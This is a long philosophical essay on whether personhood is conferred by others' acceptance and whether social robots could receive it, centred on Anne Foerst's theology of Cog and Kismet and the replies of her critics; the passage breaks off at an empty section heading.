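# Personhood conferred by community, and whether social robots can receive it

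## What it means to say that others make someone a person

Some theologians and philosophers hold that a being is a person because others accept it as one. This view has defenders in Christian theology, writing on dementia care, African philosophy and robot ethics. Its main rival is the more familiar view that a person is any being that can reason, is aware of itself, or can feel. The two views mostly agree about the people we meet every day, but they disagree about humans who cannot yet reason or no longer can, and about machines. The theologian Anne Foerst, who worked with the robots Cog and Kismet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that a robot could be a person if a human community accepted it. Judging her conclusion requires an exact statement of the claim about acceptance, which is easily confused with weaker claims that hardly anyone disputes.

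### Human beings, persons and legal persons

In everyday English, "person" is the singular of "people" and almost always means a human being. In philosophy and theology, "human being" refers to a species, while "person" refers to a status. A person is a being to whom we owe the respect and protection that we owe one another. This leaves open whether every human being is a person, and whether anything else could be.

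The distinction between persons and human beings dates back to at least the early sixth century, when Boethius observed in *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius* that nobody speaks of the person of a stone, a tree or a horse, but that we do speak of the person of a man, of God and of an angel. More than a thousand years later, Locke used "man" in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* for an animal of a certain shape. He thought that a creature of our shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man, and that a parrot that could philosophise would be a very intelligent parrot. He defined "person" separately, without mentioning shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* point out that this left room for persons who are not human.

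Reiss (2023), in *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, imagines hyperintelligent colonists from space who count only their own species as persons and conclude that they owe us no moral consideration. We would want to tell them that they had overlooked something about us. But anyone who insists that only humans can be persons has little ground to object, because the colonists are using the same reasoning.

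Moral standing is a weaker notion than personhood. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog does, and that someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner. Few of them think we owe the dog everything we owe a neighbour.

Legal personhood differs from moral personhood. A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights or duties, such as a company, and nobody thinks that dissolving a company is like killing someone. Reiss recalls a case in which the legal and moral answers differed. The British North America Act of 1867 used "he" for a single person, and many argued that only a man could therefore be a person under the Act. Five women put the question to the Supreme Court of Canada in 1927, and the court decided against them. On 18 October 1929 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's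 highest court of appeal, decided for them. The judgment changed Canadian women's legal status, but others already owed them respect before it. Conversely, Turner (2023) remarks in *Will We Know Them When We Meet Them?* that robots could receive legal protection, as animals and national parks do, without anyone holding that they are persons.

### The capacity account and its hard cases

The most common explanation of personhood, the capacity account, lists what a being must be able to do. The list usually includes some degree of self-awareness, rationality and moral awareness, and some writers add feeling.

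Boethius reached his definition of a person by elimination. Whiteness and size have no person, so a person must be a substance, a thing that exists in its own right rather than as a feature of something else. He then excluded substances without life, living things without senses, animals that sense but do not reason, and finally universals, since Cicero is a person but "man" in general is not. This left "the individual substance of a rational nature", in the usual English wording, which *The Definition of Person* (1985) quotes. He also traced the Latin *persona* to the masks that actors wore to play Hecuba or Medea. He regarded the word as a makeshift and preferred the Greek *hypostasis*, which does not suggest the stage. The derivation may still appeal to someone who believes that others confer personhood, since a role needs an audience.

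Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. He called "person" a "forensick" term, meaning that it concerns responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, Locke's persons can answer for what they did because they can think of themselves as lasting through time.

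Many human beings do not meet Locke's description. A newborn does not think of herself as the same being yesterday and today. A man in a coma is not thinking of himself, and a woman with advanced dementia may have permanently lost the ability to do so. Even sleep causes difficulty, because Locke wrote that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep do not share a consciousness, they are not the same person, and it would be unjust to punish one for the thoughts of the other.

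Some philosophers accept the consequence and deny that such humans are persons, which, as Reiss notes, is easier to say of a newborn than of a sleeping adult. Others appeal to identity over time, since the sleeper is the same individual who reasoned yesterday and will reason tomorrow. This answer works well enough for sleep, but it works less well for irreversible dementia and does not help with a child whose disability is so severe that she never has reasoned and never will. Defenders of Boethius can reply that he required only a rational *nature*, which the child has because she belongs to a kind of being that reasons. But this reply makes her personhood depend on her kind, which is close to saying that she is a person because she is human.

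The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains why it is difficult to lower the bar for personhood, which it roughly equates with "full moral status". Philosophers usually hold that a being below some threshold lacks this status, even if it has some of the relevant ability, and that everyone above the threshold has the status equally. A threshold low enough to include every human would also include a great many animals, while one high enough to exclude chimpanzees and pigs would probably exclude some humans.

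Philosophers disagree about how many humans would fall below the threshold. Eva Kittay argues that we have no reason to assume there are any. Jeff McMahan replies that the brain develops gradually before and after birth, so in some humans development has very likely stopped before the relevant abilities appeared. Philosophers have tried to include these humans by choosing abilities that more humans share, by extending the status to them as a courtesy, or by basing it on species membership. According to the 2016 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, no existing account explains why infants and cognitively impaired humans have full status without giving the same status to most animals.

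The idea that others make someone a person is appealing because people can accept someone before she has any particular ability. Long before a baby can think of herself as a self, her parents name her, talk to her and would grieve for her if she died.

### Banknotes and diamonds

Conferral is the claim that acceptance by others makes a being a person. Most importantly, it means that the being would not be a person without that acceptance.

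A banknote is money because people accept it as money. Its value is not in the paper or the ink, and if everyone stopped accepting it, it would stop being money, though nobody would have made a mistake about it. But if a prospector threw away a diamond because he thought it was gravel, he would be wrong even if everybody in the camp agreed with him.

On the conferral view, a being is a person because others accept it as one, much as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. The opposing view holds that others only recognize a personhood that is already there, as they might recognize a diamond, and so can get it wrong. This implies that everybody could be mistaken about whether a particular being is a person. Someone who believes that the human community confers personhood must deny this, or else explain what there was to be mistaken about.

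The literature's vocabulary is less consistent than this. Several philosophers use "recognition" for something that partly makes someone a person. Laitinen's *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* (2007) defends a mixed position, in which being recognised is one ingredient of full personhood, but an individual's capacities already ground basic demands about how others must treat them. Recognition consists in responding to those demands. A community that refuses to recognise someone therefore withholds something important from them, but still owes them that basic treatment.

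The claim that others confer personhood is different from the claim that people need others in order to develop. Children who grow up without care and conversation suffer terribly, and a child learns to say "I" from people who address her as "you". It does not follow that her personhood consists in their addressing her, just as a child who learned to walk by holding someone's hand can later walk without it. Harris (1998), in *Should We Say that Personhood Is Relational?*, accuses theologians of confusing the two claims. She grants that we develop as persons in relation to others and finds the insight valuable, but she calls the further claim that personhood is itself relational "logically confused and ethically precarious". One of her examples is the psychologist Rom Harré, whose view that an infant becomes a person through being treated as one had influenced theologians. As Harris reads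 him, Harré meant that infants depend on others to acquire certain abilities, above all the ability to refer to themselves, which is compatible with the capacity account.

Some writers do make the stronger claim. Turner describes a "radically relational" approach on which a person is the unfinished history of her relationships, rather than someone who exists before them. In Turner's summary, persons are beings that other persons treat as persons and that appear to understand themselves as persons. The second condition looks a good deal like a capacity, so even on this approach personhood is not purely conferred by others.

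The claim that others make someone a person is also commonly confused with a claim about how we find out that someone is a person. We usually take it for granted from the start that a neighbour is a person, without testing her. Turner, drawing on the philosopher Chappell, thinks we would come to know robot persons in much the same way, by presuming that each is a person until something shows us otherwise. That may be good advice, but it is advice about knowledge, and it fits the diamond at least as well as the banknote. If I hear a rustle in the garden, take it for a burglar and then find a hedgehog, I have corrected an error without taking personhood away from anybody. Turner blurs this distinction when he describes a process in which we may see personhood "granted and rescinded many times". The remark is harmless if it means that our opinion changes, but it needs much more argument if it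 means that personhood itself comes and goes.

### Who does the conferring

If personhood is conferred, it could be conferred by God, a community, one individual or a state. Which of these confers it determines who can be left out, whether anyone can take the status back, and whether a robot could receive it.

If God confers personhood, then human beings can be wrong about who has it, and they can neither grant it nor take it away. Turner discusses two theologians who ground personhood in relation to God. For the Orthodox theologian John Zizioulas, persons exist only in communion, as the Father never exists without the Son and the Spirit. Humans are persons because they share through baptism in the Son's relation to the Father. David Kelsey rejects this use of the Trinity and begins from the unique way God relates to human beings, whom he creates as living human bodies. Neither theologian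 makes intelligence the test. Yet on Turner's reading both exclude robots, and human affection for a robot would not change that, because humans do not confer personhood. A theologian can therefore believe that relationship makes persons and still reject Foerst's conclusion.

A robot has better prospects if a human community confers personhood, but then we need to know which community, and how many of its members must agree. Reiss also raises the worry that someone for whom nobody cares would be less of a person than someone with plenty of friends. If a single individual is enough, personhood becomes very easy to acquire. Reiss repeats a story from the writer P. W. Singer about a soldier who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to try to rescue a damaged robot. His devotion was real, but I doubt many people would say it made the robot a person.

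States can confer *legal* personhood. A parliament can create a new kind of company by passing a law. It is much less clear whether a parliament could also create a being to whom we owe what we owe one another, and the Canadian case gives us reason to hesitate before assuming it could.

### The image of God

The theological side of the debate depends on the statement in Genesis 1 that God made human beings in his own image. The phrase is rare in scripture, and theologians have never agreed on its meaning. Reiss writes that they have mainly looked for what sets humans apart in our attributes, our function or vocation, and our relationships.

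On the first reading, the image of God is an ability, most often reason. This is a religious version of the capacity account, and it has the same difficulty with newborns. Other interpreters take the image to be a task, either caring for the earth or ruling it on God's behalf. A newborn cannot do that either, though one may answer that God gave the task to humanity as a whole. On the third reading, the image lies in humans' relationship with God and with one another. This reading fits the idea of conferred personhood most naturally, since God can begin a relationship with a being that has nothing to offer in return.

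Still, one can hold the relational reading without believing that relationships confer personhood. According to Turner, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who follows Karl Barth in understanding the image of God relationally, prefers not to discuss artificial intelligence in terms of personhood. She argues that something either is or isn't a person, while relationships come in many degrees. To get from her position to Foerst's, one has to add that the relationship *bestows* personhood and that human beings can do some of the bestowing.

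In *The Relational Turn in Understanding Personhood*, Watts and Dorobantu (2023) ask whether a robot could be a person and whether a robot could be relational, and they remark that some people would call these the same question. Anyone who believes that a community confers personhood needs to keep them separate. A newborn's family accepts her without requiring her to reciprocate, and conferral looked attractive because it includes humans like her. It is then hard to see why a robot should have to reciprocate. If being accepted makes someone a person, are the robots that people accept also persons?

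## Cog, Kismet and the image of God as a promise

Foerst came to this question through Cog and Kismet, two robots at MIT. In 1998 she used Cog to think about human beings, and her interpretation of the image of God removed one common reason for setting humans apart from machines. She did not claim then that either robot was or could become a person, and her 1998 work is not enough to support her later claim that a robot could become one through acceptance.

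### Two robots built to learn from people

Cog was a humanoid robot with a head, a torso, two arms and two hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had previously built machines that behaved like insects, and Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* traces Cog to his wish to build an android inspired by Commander Data of *Star Trek*. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) aimed to build a dexterous general-purpose robot and to understand human cognition better. They expected to learn more from the attempt than from the finished machine.

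Most earlier AI researchers had treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which a computer could do without a body. They wrote programs that proved theorems or played chess. Brooks and his group thought this left out most of what makes people intelligent. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) give the example of putting a jug of milk in the refrigerator. The arm swings like a pendulum, so a person only has to guide it a little instead of planning the whole movement.

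The researchers built Cog's arms on this principle. Each joint had its own oscillator, which produced a rhythm and adjusted it in response to that joint's sensors. No central controller coordinated the joints, and the oscillators affected one another only through the physical arm. The two arms moved independently, but when the researchers linked them with a slinky toy, its pull synchronized them.

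The rest of the robot followed the same plan, with no single brain directing the body. In *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, Foerst (1998) describes slow processors in the joints that handled local movement and faster boards that ran more complex behaviour. Each board could connect to up to eight others.

The builders wanted Cog to learn as an infant does, using each simple skill to acquire a harder one. Cog first learned to shift its eyes quickly to something it saw, and then used what it had learned to help it learn to point. Infants also depend on adults, who simplify a task, draw attention to what matters and let the child enjoy success before she can manage alone. The builders gave Cog a human shape partly to encourage people to treat it as adults treat infants.

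Cynthia Breazeal, who had worked on Cog's vision, built Kismet, a robotic head, to pursue the social side of learning. According to MIT's *Kismet, the robot*, it could see, hear, make vocal sounds, turn its eyes and head, and change its facial expression. Breazeal's doctoral thesis, *Sociable machines* (2000), compares its interactions with people to those between infants and parents. Discover (1998) reported that she had programmed it with drives that needed satisfying, like a baby's, and that it looked happy when it saw people. It was not yet learning at that stage.

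Brooks (2005), in *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, explains how Kismet responded to speech. The software analysed the melody of a voice and classified it as praise, prohibition, soothing or a call for attention. The result changed the robot's internal model of emotion, which produced a matching facial expression, happy after praise and sorrowful after a scolding. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, write that for a robot to interact socially, the human must *believe* that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. By that standard, the design worked if a visitor believed Kismet was pleased to see her, whether or not it was.

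The theory behind Cog and Kismet is that a machine needs a body and the company of people to *develop* human intelligence. This is a claim about how abilities arise, as is Harré's view of infants on Harris's reading, and a defender of the capacity account can accept all of it.

Kismet's working life was short. MIT News' *Kismet lands at MIT Museum* (2003) announced that the robot would join an exhibition there on 18 April 2003. Brooks's final report to DARPA, the American defence research agency, lists results on Cog from July 2003 to July 2004, although some accounts say that work on Cog also stopped in 2003. DARPA hoped that soldiers would one day instruct robots as easily as they instruct one another. By July 2004, Cog could find the edges of an object by tapping it, learn about tools from people who demonstrated them, and play a drum or a tambourine. These were real achievements, but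 far from the general competence of a small child. Cog also went to the museum, where Lonely Planet lists it alongside Kismet.

### Why a theologian joined the laboratory

Foerst was a postdoctoral fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also affiliated with Harvard Divinity School and funded by the German Research Society. Her article, published in March 1998 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, concerns only Cog. In it she thanks Brooks and Breazeal, among others, as members of her research group.

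Foerst explained her choice of workplace in *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog* (1998), a later reply to her critics. Someone who works between religion and science can argue from her own worldview, argue from a level above both, or join the other community and learn its language. Foerst chose to join, and for the sake of the conversation she accepted the researchers' assumption that Cog could in principle become humanlike.

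She thought the usual defence of human uniqueness had failed. If human dignity depends on an ability that machines lack, each new machine puts it in doubt. Critics of artificial intelligence would list what people can do and machines cannot, then had to shorten the list as the machines improved. Her example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who followed *What Computers Can't Do* with *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Brooks and his colleagues had a reply even to critics who fell back on consciousness, which they regarded as an illusion that arises in a sufficiently complex brain and might also arise in a sufficiently complex robot.

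Foerst proposed treating the scientific and religious accounts of human beings as stories that we partly construct and that tell us something about ourselves. She called this approach "symbolic" and proposed it in place of the "Cartesian" one, which treats both accounts as descriptions of one objective reality, so that people must either choose between them or fit them together. In the symbolic approach, Cog is a story about the mechanisms that make us work and Genesis is a story about our worth, and nobody has to refute one to be moved by the other.

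Foerst illustrates this with the Kanizsa triangle, a well-known drawing of three incomplete circles. Most viewers see a triangle in the space between them. For those viewers, she writes, the triangle is as real as the circles, although no one can prove empirically that it exists. The example is risky for her purpose because most people who learn how the drawing works conclude that the triangle is an illusion, and a reader could conclude the same about human dignity.

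In her reply, Foerst affirmed that reality exists independently of us and denied only that anyone can describe it in an objective and universally acceptable way. She also conceded that the image of God and the builders' mechanical view of humans could not both be facts. Treating them as stories let a theologian and an engineer keep talking, but it did not settle whether an engineer who rejects the theological story is mistaken about anything.

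### God's promise and the hearer's trust

The church fathers identified the image of God with the highest part of a human being, the seat of reason and virtue. Foerst prefers a reading she finds in Martin Luther, in which humans share bodily existence with the animals and the image of God expresses God's consolation to humans and his relationship with them. The image is therefore God's promise to begin and maintain a relationship with human beings, not a skill or ability.

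Foerst's account of this promise draws on the theologian Oswald Bayer, who drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin used the term "performative" for an utterance that does what it says. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, whereas someone who says "It is raining" only reports a fact. Following Bayer, Foerst takes God's declaration that humans are in his image to be a performative. On this reading, the declaration creates a relationship rather than reporting an existing likeness, and only a broken promise could destroy that relationship.

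This is a fairly pure case of conferral, with God as the conferrer. Foerst takes it to mean that God has chosen humans as partners, which supports every person's value and dignity, and has made them responsible for the rest of creation, so that their dominion over animals is a duty of care. She also infers that humans need community, because God gave the image to man and woman together. At this point she treats community as something persons need in order to live as they should, but not yet as the source of their personhood.

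She then adds a condition that, as she says, an ordinary promise lacks. God's declaration takes effect only if the human who hears it trusts God, whereas a borrower who promises to repay a loan owes the money even if the lender doubts him.

Requiring trust causes trouble for the humans whom a relational reading of the image of God was supposed to help. A newborn cannot trust a promise she has never heard, and a man in a coma is not trusting anyone. Trusting is an ability, as reasoning is, so if the image is a relationship that exists only where there is trust, they seem to lack it, just as they did when theologians identified the image with reason.

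Foerst's reply in September suggests a solution, although she was writing about unbelievers. She says God's commitment to us is universal and valid, while our own commitment establishes the relationship. A believer can therefore be confident that researchers without faith are under God's promise, and should accept them as "fellow images of God". If they already are, the promise alone must be enough to make someone an image of God, and trust would add something else, perhaps the hearer's own part in the relationship. This reading would also include newborns, but it would mean giving up the March claim that the promise does nothing for a hearer without faith.

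### Humans, animals and machines

Foerst concludes that being made in God's image marks no difference in quality between humans and animals, and therefore none between humans and machines. This appears to contradict her summary of Luther, in which the image does set humans apart from animals. The two statements are compatible if a difference in relationship need not be a difference in quality. When a couple adopt one child from an orphanage, she becomes their daughter and so differs from the other children there, but they need not have found anything in her that the others lacked.

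The step from animals to machines is weaker than Foerst makes it sound. Animals are alive and many can suffer, so someone could hold that we share with them the very qualities that Cog lacks. Her conclusion follows only from the broader premise that the image of God is not a quality at all. On that premise, the image cannot mark a qualitative difference between humans and anything else, including stones, but some other quality might still separate us from machines. The premise also gives no reason to think that God has made a promise to a robot.

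In 1998, Foerst presented Cog as a "thinking tool" and never called it a person. Her view was close to that of its builders. In *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues describe Cog as a robot for exploring theories of human intelligence. Foerst noted that every newborn has more abilities than Cog, and she thought that the difficulty of building the robot, and its likely failure, should increase our respect for human beings. She did call Cog "a creature, created by us" and saw God's creative power mirrored in it, but she was praising the builders' creativity.

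### The replies in *Zygon*

The journal published two responses in June 1998. Mary Gerhart, a professor of religious studies, and Allan Melvin Russell, a physicist, wrote the more critical one, *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God* (Gerhart and Russell, 1998). They noticed that Foerst asks for far more likeness between Cog and humans than between humans and God. For Foerst, Cog must look and move like a human being to learn to behave like one. By the same reasoning, they argue, humans should bear some real likeness to God to learn to relate to him. Yet Foerst allows only a promise, which they complain "seems rather like picking up a puppy at the pound".

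The puppy comparison is less damaging than it looks. A puppy does not have to resemble its new owner or earn its place, which may appeal to anyone who wants dignity to be independent of ability. The more serious worry is that people sometimes return puppies, so dignity that is conferred might also be withdrawn. Foerst can answer that God keeps his promises, but she could not give that answer if human beings conferred the dignity.

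Gerhart and Russell's objection based on the wording of Genesis is harder to answer. The text uses two words, "image" and "likeness". They report that scholars take the first to mean something like an exact replica and the second to soften it. Neither word means a promise. Theologians already call a promise of lasting relationship a "covenant", and Gerhart and Russell suspect that Foerst's account of the image is really an account of the covenant.

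Gerhart and Russell also noticed that Foerst describes humans by what they can do. She writes that God has created "beings God can talk to, beings who listen and answer", which seemed to them closer to a definition of humankind than to a promise. The point deserves more attention than they gave it, because listening and answering are abilities. A newborn has at most the beginnings of them, and Brooks and Breazeal were trying to build them into robots. If being God's partner requires these abilities, Foerst's account starts to resemble the capacity account she wanted to leave behind.

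Their sharpest remark was that Foerst offers "a bleached theology and a romanticized robotology". She had said that people reacted to Cog with a mixture of fascination and fear, which reminded them of the theologian Rudolf Otto's account of meeting the divine, but they found her account of the relationship with God placid. They asked whether she had data on these reactions, since audiences had watched the robots in *Star Wars* without such fear. Foerst cited Sherry Turkle's sociological research and her own experience with visitors and audiences, but gave no figures.

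The other response, Reich's *Cog and God* (1998), was friendlier. Reich largely agreed with Foerst and wished the project well, but asked which psychological theory lay behind the robot. Close relationships can transform or damage a child, and he asked how Cog experiences them and what they do to "him" (Reich's pronoun for the robot). He also asked whether Cog could develop religiously. These questions concern Cog's own side of a relationship, so observing how people treat the robot would not answer them.

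Reich also doubted that scientists would recognise themselves in Foerst's image of God. He suggested a God who experiments and learns, and an earth with some independence, because scientists who think in terms of evolution might find that easier to connect with. He wanted a picture that both sides could see. Foerst was more willing to leave the researchers with the answers they had chosen and to let the two sides exchange stories.

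In her September reply, Foerst agreed that the parallel between God's relationship to us and ours to Cog was fruitful. She enjoyed the thought that God might have created humans to learn about himself, as the builders made Cog to learn about themselves. She had left the parallel out because her main concern was the relationship between theologians and AI researchers, and the parallel assumes that God exists, an assumption the builders did not share. This explains the omission well enough, but not why "image" should mean "promise", and the objection from the wording of Genesis still stands.

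Foerst also said that all her commentators wrongly thought she was too optimistic about Cog. She expected it to fail. Even Brooks's insect robots, which were among the best anyone had built, fell short of real insects. But she refused to use that expectation against the project, because a theology that relied on Cog's failure would be undermined if a later robot succeeded.

Gerhart and Russell also asked whether there are ethical limits on how we may treat Cog, and whether we may "trash" it once we have finished with it. Foerst's reply does not answer this, but her article contains the beginnings of an answer, because she holds that humans owe care to the rest of creation and she calls Cog a creature. If that duty extends to things we have made ourselves, Cog might have some moral standing, though it would still be far from being a person.

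## Foerst's argument that accepted robots become persons

By 2000 Foerst was claiming that a robot could be a person, which she had not claimed in *Zygon*. She defended the claim in an essay that year, in her book *God in the Machine* (2004), in the article "Robots and Theology" (2009), and in a later essay for the World Association for Christian Communication. Her reasons changed from one text to the next. This account of the book draws on interviews, reviews and a dissertation that quotes it, and the account of the 2009 article draws on replies to it.

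Her motive changed much less, and she had explained it before any of these texts appeared. Religion News Service (1999) reported her asking whether we should welcome robots that look like us, act like us and are aware, and whether we should baptise them. She was concerned mainly with people, because humans have often shut other humans out by calling them "just a Jew or just an African". She thought that widening our criteria to include chimpanzees and some smart robots would make us less likely to leave anyone out.

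### Commander Data and his friends

The main example in Foerst's *Robot: Child of God* (2000) comes from *Star Trek*, in which the android Commander Data serves as an officer on a starship. In the episode Foerst retells, the crew want to take him apart, see how he works and build copies. Data fears that he will not survive, so he resigns, and a dispute begins over whether he can resign or is the property of Star Fleet. It turns into an argument about whether he has a soul. The final decision is that he has as much right as we do to search for his own.

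Foerst emphasizes that Data has friends and a sexual relationship, and that most of the crew do not regard him as a mere machine. She concludes that a robot is a person if it is like us and humans accept it as one of us.

Data is an awkward example for this conclusion. He needs a ruling because people with power over him have not accepted him, and viewers who take his side think those people are wrong about him. Foerst can reply that acceptance by Data's friends was enough, but then an identical, newly built android with no friends would have had no case against the people who wanted to dismantle it.

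Foerst's conclusion, taken by itself, also falls short of conferral. She says that an accepted robot is a person, but not that a robot nobody accepts is not one. Elsewhere in the essay she goes further. She writes of "assigning" personhood, and of a value that a being's friends have assigned to it and that is hard to take away. Combined with her reading of the image of God as a promise, these remarks suggest the following argument:

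1. Human beings are persons because God has promised them a relationship, not because of any ability.
2. Acceptance by other people is a relationship of the same kind, so it can also make a being a person.
3. People can accept a robot that is sufficiently like them.
4. Therefore, a robot that is sufficiently like us, and that people accept, is a person.

Foerst hardly argues for the second premise, that human acceptance can confer personhood as God's promise does. She says more about how readily people accept machines, citing the owners of Tamagotchis and Furbies, two electronic toys of the 1990s, who treated them as living things. She does not conclude that the toys were persons. She describes AI researchers as a safeguard against "too much projection", because they build and repair the machines and are most likely to know when one has become more than a machine.

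If acceptance makes a robot a person, it is strange to give this job to an engineer. Examining the machine can show her how it works, but not whether anyone has accepted it. If her opinion matters, then personhood must also depend on something about the machine itself.

Foerst writes that she would find it hard not to assign personhood to a creature with "the appropriate degree of complexity", but she does not say what degree is appropriate. This condition presumably excludes the Furby, but a machine's complexity does not depend on whether it has friends. In the next paragraph, she writes that every person's value rests on God's promise alone and not on abilities.

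The two statements would be consistent if complexity mattered only because people will not accept anything simpler, but many people happily accepted the toys. They would also be consistent if robots had to be complex and humans did not, because God has already made his promise to humans. However, that would hold humans and machines to different standards, and Foerst wanted to stop drawing such distinctions.

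### A part in other people's stories

*God in the Machine* contains a more inclusive idea of personhood, which Foerst explained in a February 2005 Boston Globe interview reprinted by Glenn (2012) in *BRAINIAC Q&A (17)*. She said that being human means needing to take part in telling the stories by which we make sense of the world and ourselves. Being a person only requires playing a role in that process, even a passive one. Babies and people with Alzheimer's disease do not tell their own stories, but the rest of us include them in ours. Foerst thought the same was true of humanoid robots, so they could be persons without being human.

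For Foerst, it is harder to be human than to be a person, whereas philosophers usually assume the reverse. She is not using "human" as the name of a species here. Her account of persons can include newborns, who could not meet her 1998 condition of trusting God, because a baby has a place in the family's stories from birth, and often before.

Having a place in people's stories is not enough to make something a person. A family's stories can include its dog and the house it had to sell, and many people's stories include Commander Data, who is a fictional character.

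In his review of *God in the Machine* (2006), Montgomery similarly objects that Foerst relies on "bonding" without defining it, and that people bond with all sorts of things. He loved his first car, a 1976 El Camino, yet nobody accused him of torture or murder when he wrecked it in a demolition derby. His other example is ELIZA, an early conversation program by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave her alone with it until she had finished telling it about her private life.

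Foerst can answer that Montgomery was fond of his car but never accepted it as one of us. ELIZA is harder to dismiss, because the secretary treated it much as she might have treated a confidant. In Berkeley Groks' *Deus ex Machina* (2004), Foerst said that Weizenbaum had turned against AI when his students used ELIZA to work through their personal problems. He had also invited her to MIT, probably, she thought, in the hope that she would become a critic too, but she never did. On the last page of the book, which Montgomery quotes, she expects our stories to include "some nonhuman critters". If only some nonhumans belong in those stories, she needs a criterion for choosing them, and a passive role in a story does not provide one.

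In other interviews, Foerst set a stricter standard for personhood. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Robots & Humanity* (December 2004), she expected robots to reach a level in future decades at which we could consider them persons. Even identical machines would develop different personalities from their different experiences, and we would have to ask whether we had the right to turn one off. By the following February, she required only that humanoid robots play a passive role in our lives, as Kismet had for years. Kismet meets the later standard but not the earlier one, and only the later one makes acceptance sufficient for personhood.

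The book also makes an argument that does not depend on stories. *The Robot as Person*, an Emory University dissertation (DeBaets, 2012), quotes Foerst's claim that "every empirical criterion that might exclude Kismet" from the community of persons would also exclude human beings. If we refuse to exclude any human, it seems we cannot exclude Kismet either.

As stated, this is false, because being alive is an empirical criterion that excludes Kismet but no living human. Using this criterion doesn't require counting everything alive as a person, since life might be necessary for personhood but not sufficient. Membership of our species also excludes Kismet and includes every human. Foerst could answer that neither criterion is morally relevant, and the example of the space colonists who count only their own species supports that answer for species membership. But she would have to argue for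 it, and it is far from obvious that life is morally irrelevant. Even if she succeeded, she would only have removed some reasons for excluding Kismet, not given a reason to include it. Acceptance would also play no part in her argument, which would apply equally to an unloved robot.

Foerst also told Berkeley Groks that scientists may treat humans as machines for the purposes of medicine, but that to establish dignity and personhood, or to fight genocide, she had to assume that humans are "more than machine", because otherwise she could give no reason for protecting them. She considered both stories true in their own contexts and saw no need to reconcile them. But a robot is a machine, so if a human's personhood requires a story in which the human is more than that, a robot's personhood would seem to require one too. Foerst would then have to say what makes the robot more than a machine.

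### Estrangement and the replies of 2009

The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *God in the Machine* found Foerst less persuasive on personhood than on the importance of having a body, and noted that her case relied heavily on the theologian Paul Tillich's concepts of sin and justification. Tillich described sin as estrangement from God, from other people and from oneself, and justification as God's acceptance of people in that condition.

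Estrangement is central to "Robots and Theology", which appeared with invited replies in the journal *Erwägen Wissen Ethik*. In one reply, *Building Persons is a Choice*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2009) quotes Foerst as finding "no reason to deny" the rights of personhood to a robot that was demonstrably estranged.

Bryson describes estrangement without reference to God, as a kind of self-knowledge. Every animal has some model of which parts of the world it controls. Humans also know that each of them is just one more "other", that they cannot see into anyone else's mind, and that they understand even themselves imperfectly.

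Bryson argues that a programmer could easily give a computer this knowledge, because a program can read any part of the machine's memory, including the part that contains the program. Making the machine feel anguish about its limits would be much harder. In her view, humans feel this anguish because evolution gave us a motive to seek one another's company.

Foerst therefore has to choose between two readings of estrangement. If it is only knowledge, a fairly ordinary program could be a person. If it is anguish, a robot qualifies because of what it can feel, which is a version of the capacity account. On either reading, a robot could be a person without anyone accepting it. A robot suffering from its isolation on a distant planet would meet the condition, and people who denied that it was a person would be mistaken.

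On a more sympathetic reading, estrangement and acceptance may be connected because only a being that suffers from being alone can benefit when others accept it. This would explain why Foerst, following Tillich, cared about both, and it would rule out the Furby. But it would also mean that a robot needed certain abilities before it could benefit from acceptance.

Bryson allows that robots could become persons. She calls every definition of personhood a social construct, and thinks a robot would become a person only if people first built it to be one and then declared that it was. This view is closer to conferral than Foerst's own 2009 argument. But it also means that people can refuse to make robots persons, and Bryson thinks they should.

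She wants builders to make robots that nobody has obligations towards. A wireless network should continuously back up each robot's "brain", and its body should be a mass-produced part that the owner can easily replace. Then nobody in a burning building would hesitate over whether to save the robot or the human. We can never fully replicate the mind of a person or animal once it is gone, but we can decide in advance to build robots whose minds we can replicate.

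Backups can keep a robot from being permanently lost, but they would not make it acceptable to hurt a robot that could feel pain. Bryson's proposal therefore works only if builders also avoid making robots that can suffer, which is presumably part of what she intends. Engineers also cannot fully control what people come to regard as irreplaceable. For example, a child who loses her teddy bear will want that same bear back, even if a shop has identical ones.

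Bryson also remarks that people always deny personhood for the same reason, "conflict for resources". Robots with claims on us would compete with humans for time, space and money, and she admits she is too fond of her family to dismiss them in favour of the products of her mind. This is a good reason not to create new claimants but a poor one for ignoring those who already exist, since slaveholders also had resources at stake. Her argument is therefore stronger when she addresses robot designers than it would be if she were addressing an estranged robot that already existed.

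The American military was already funding research on making robots more ethical, and Foerst also feared that someone might then try to make robots legally responsible for what they did. She thought this would let humans evade responsibility for their own creations.

Matthias (2009), in *Robots, theology and the personhood of nonhumans*, argued that Foerst had misunderstood the aims and metaphysical basis of artificial intelligence and artificial life, and that the technology was far more varied than the artifacts she considered. Most AI researchers have indeed never tried to build anything like Cog, and someone who designs a program to detect fraud need not hold any theory of human nature. The point about metaphysics needs some qualification, because in 2004 Foerst had distinguished between scientists who treat humans as machines for practical purposes and those who conclude that humans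 are nothing more, and she praised Brooks for doing only the former. Matthias's criticism also does not address the narrower question of whether a robot that people do accept is a person, which it might be even if it is nothing like the rest of AI.

### One machine and one owner

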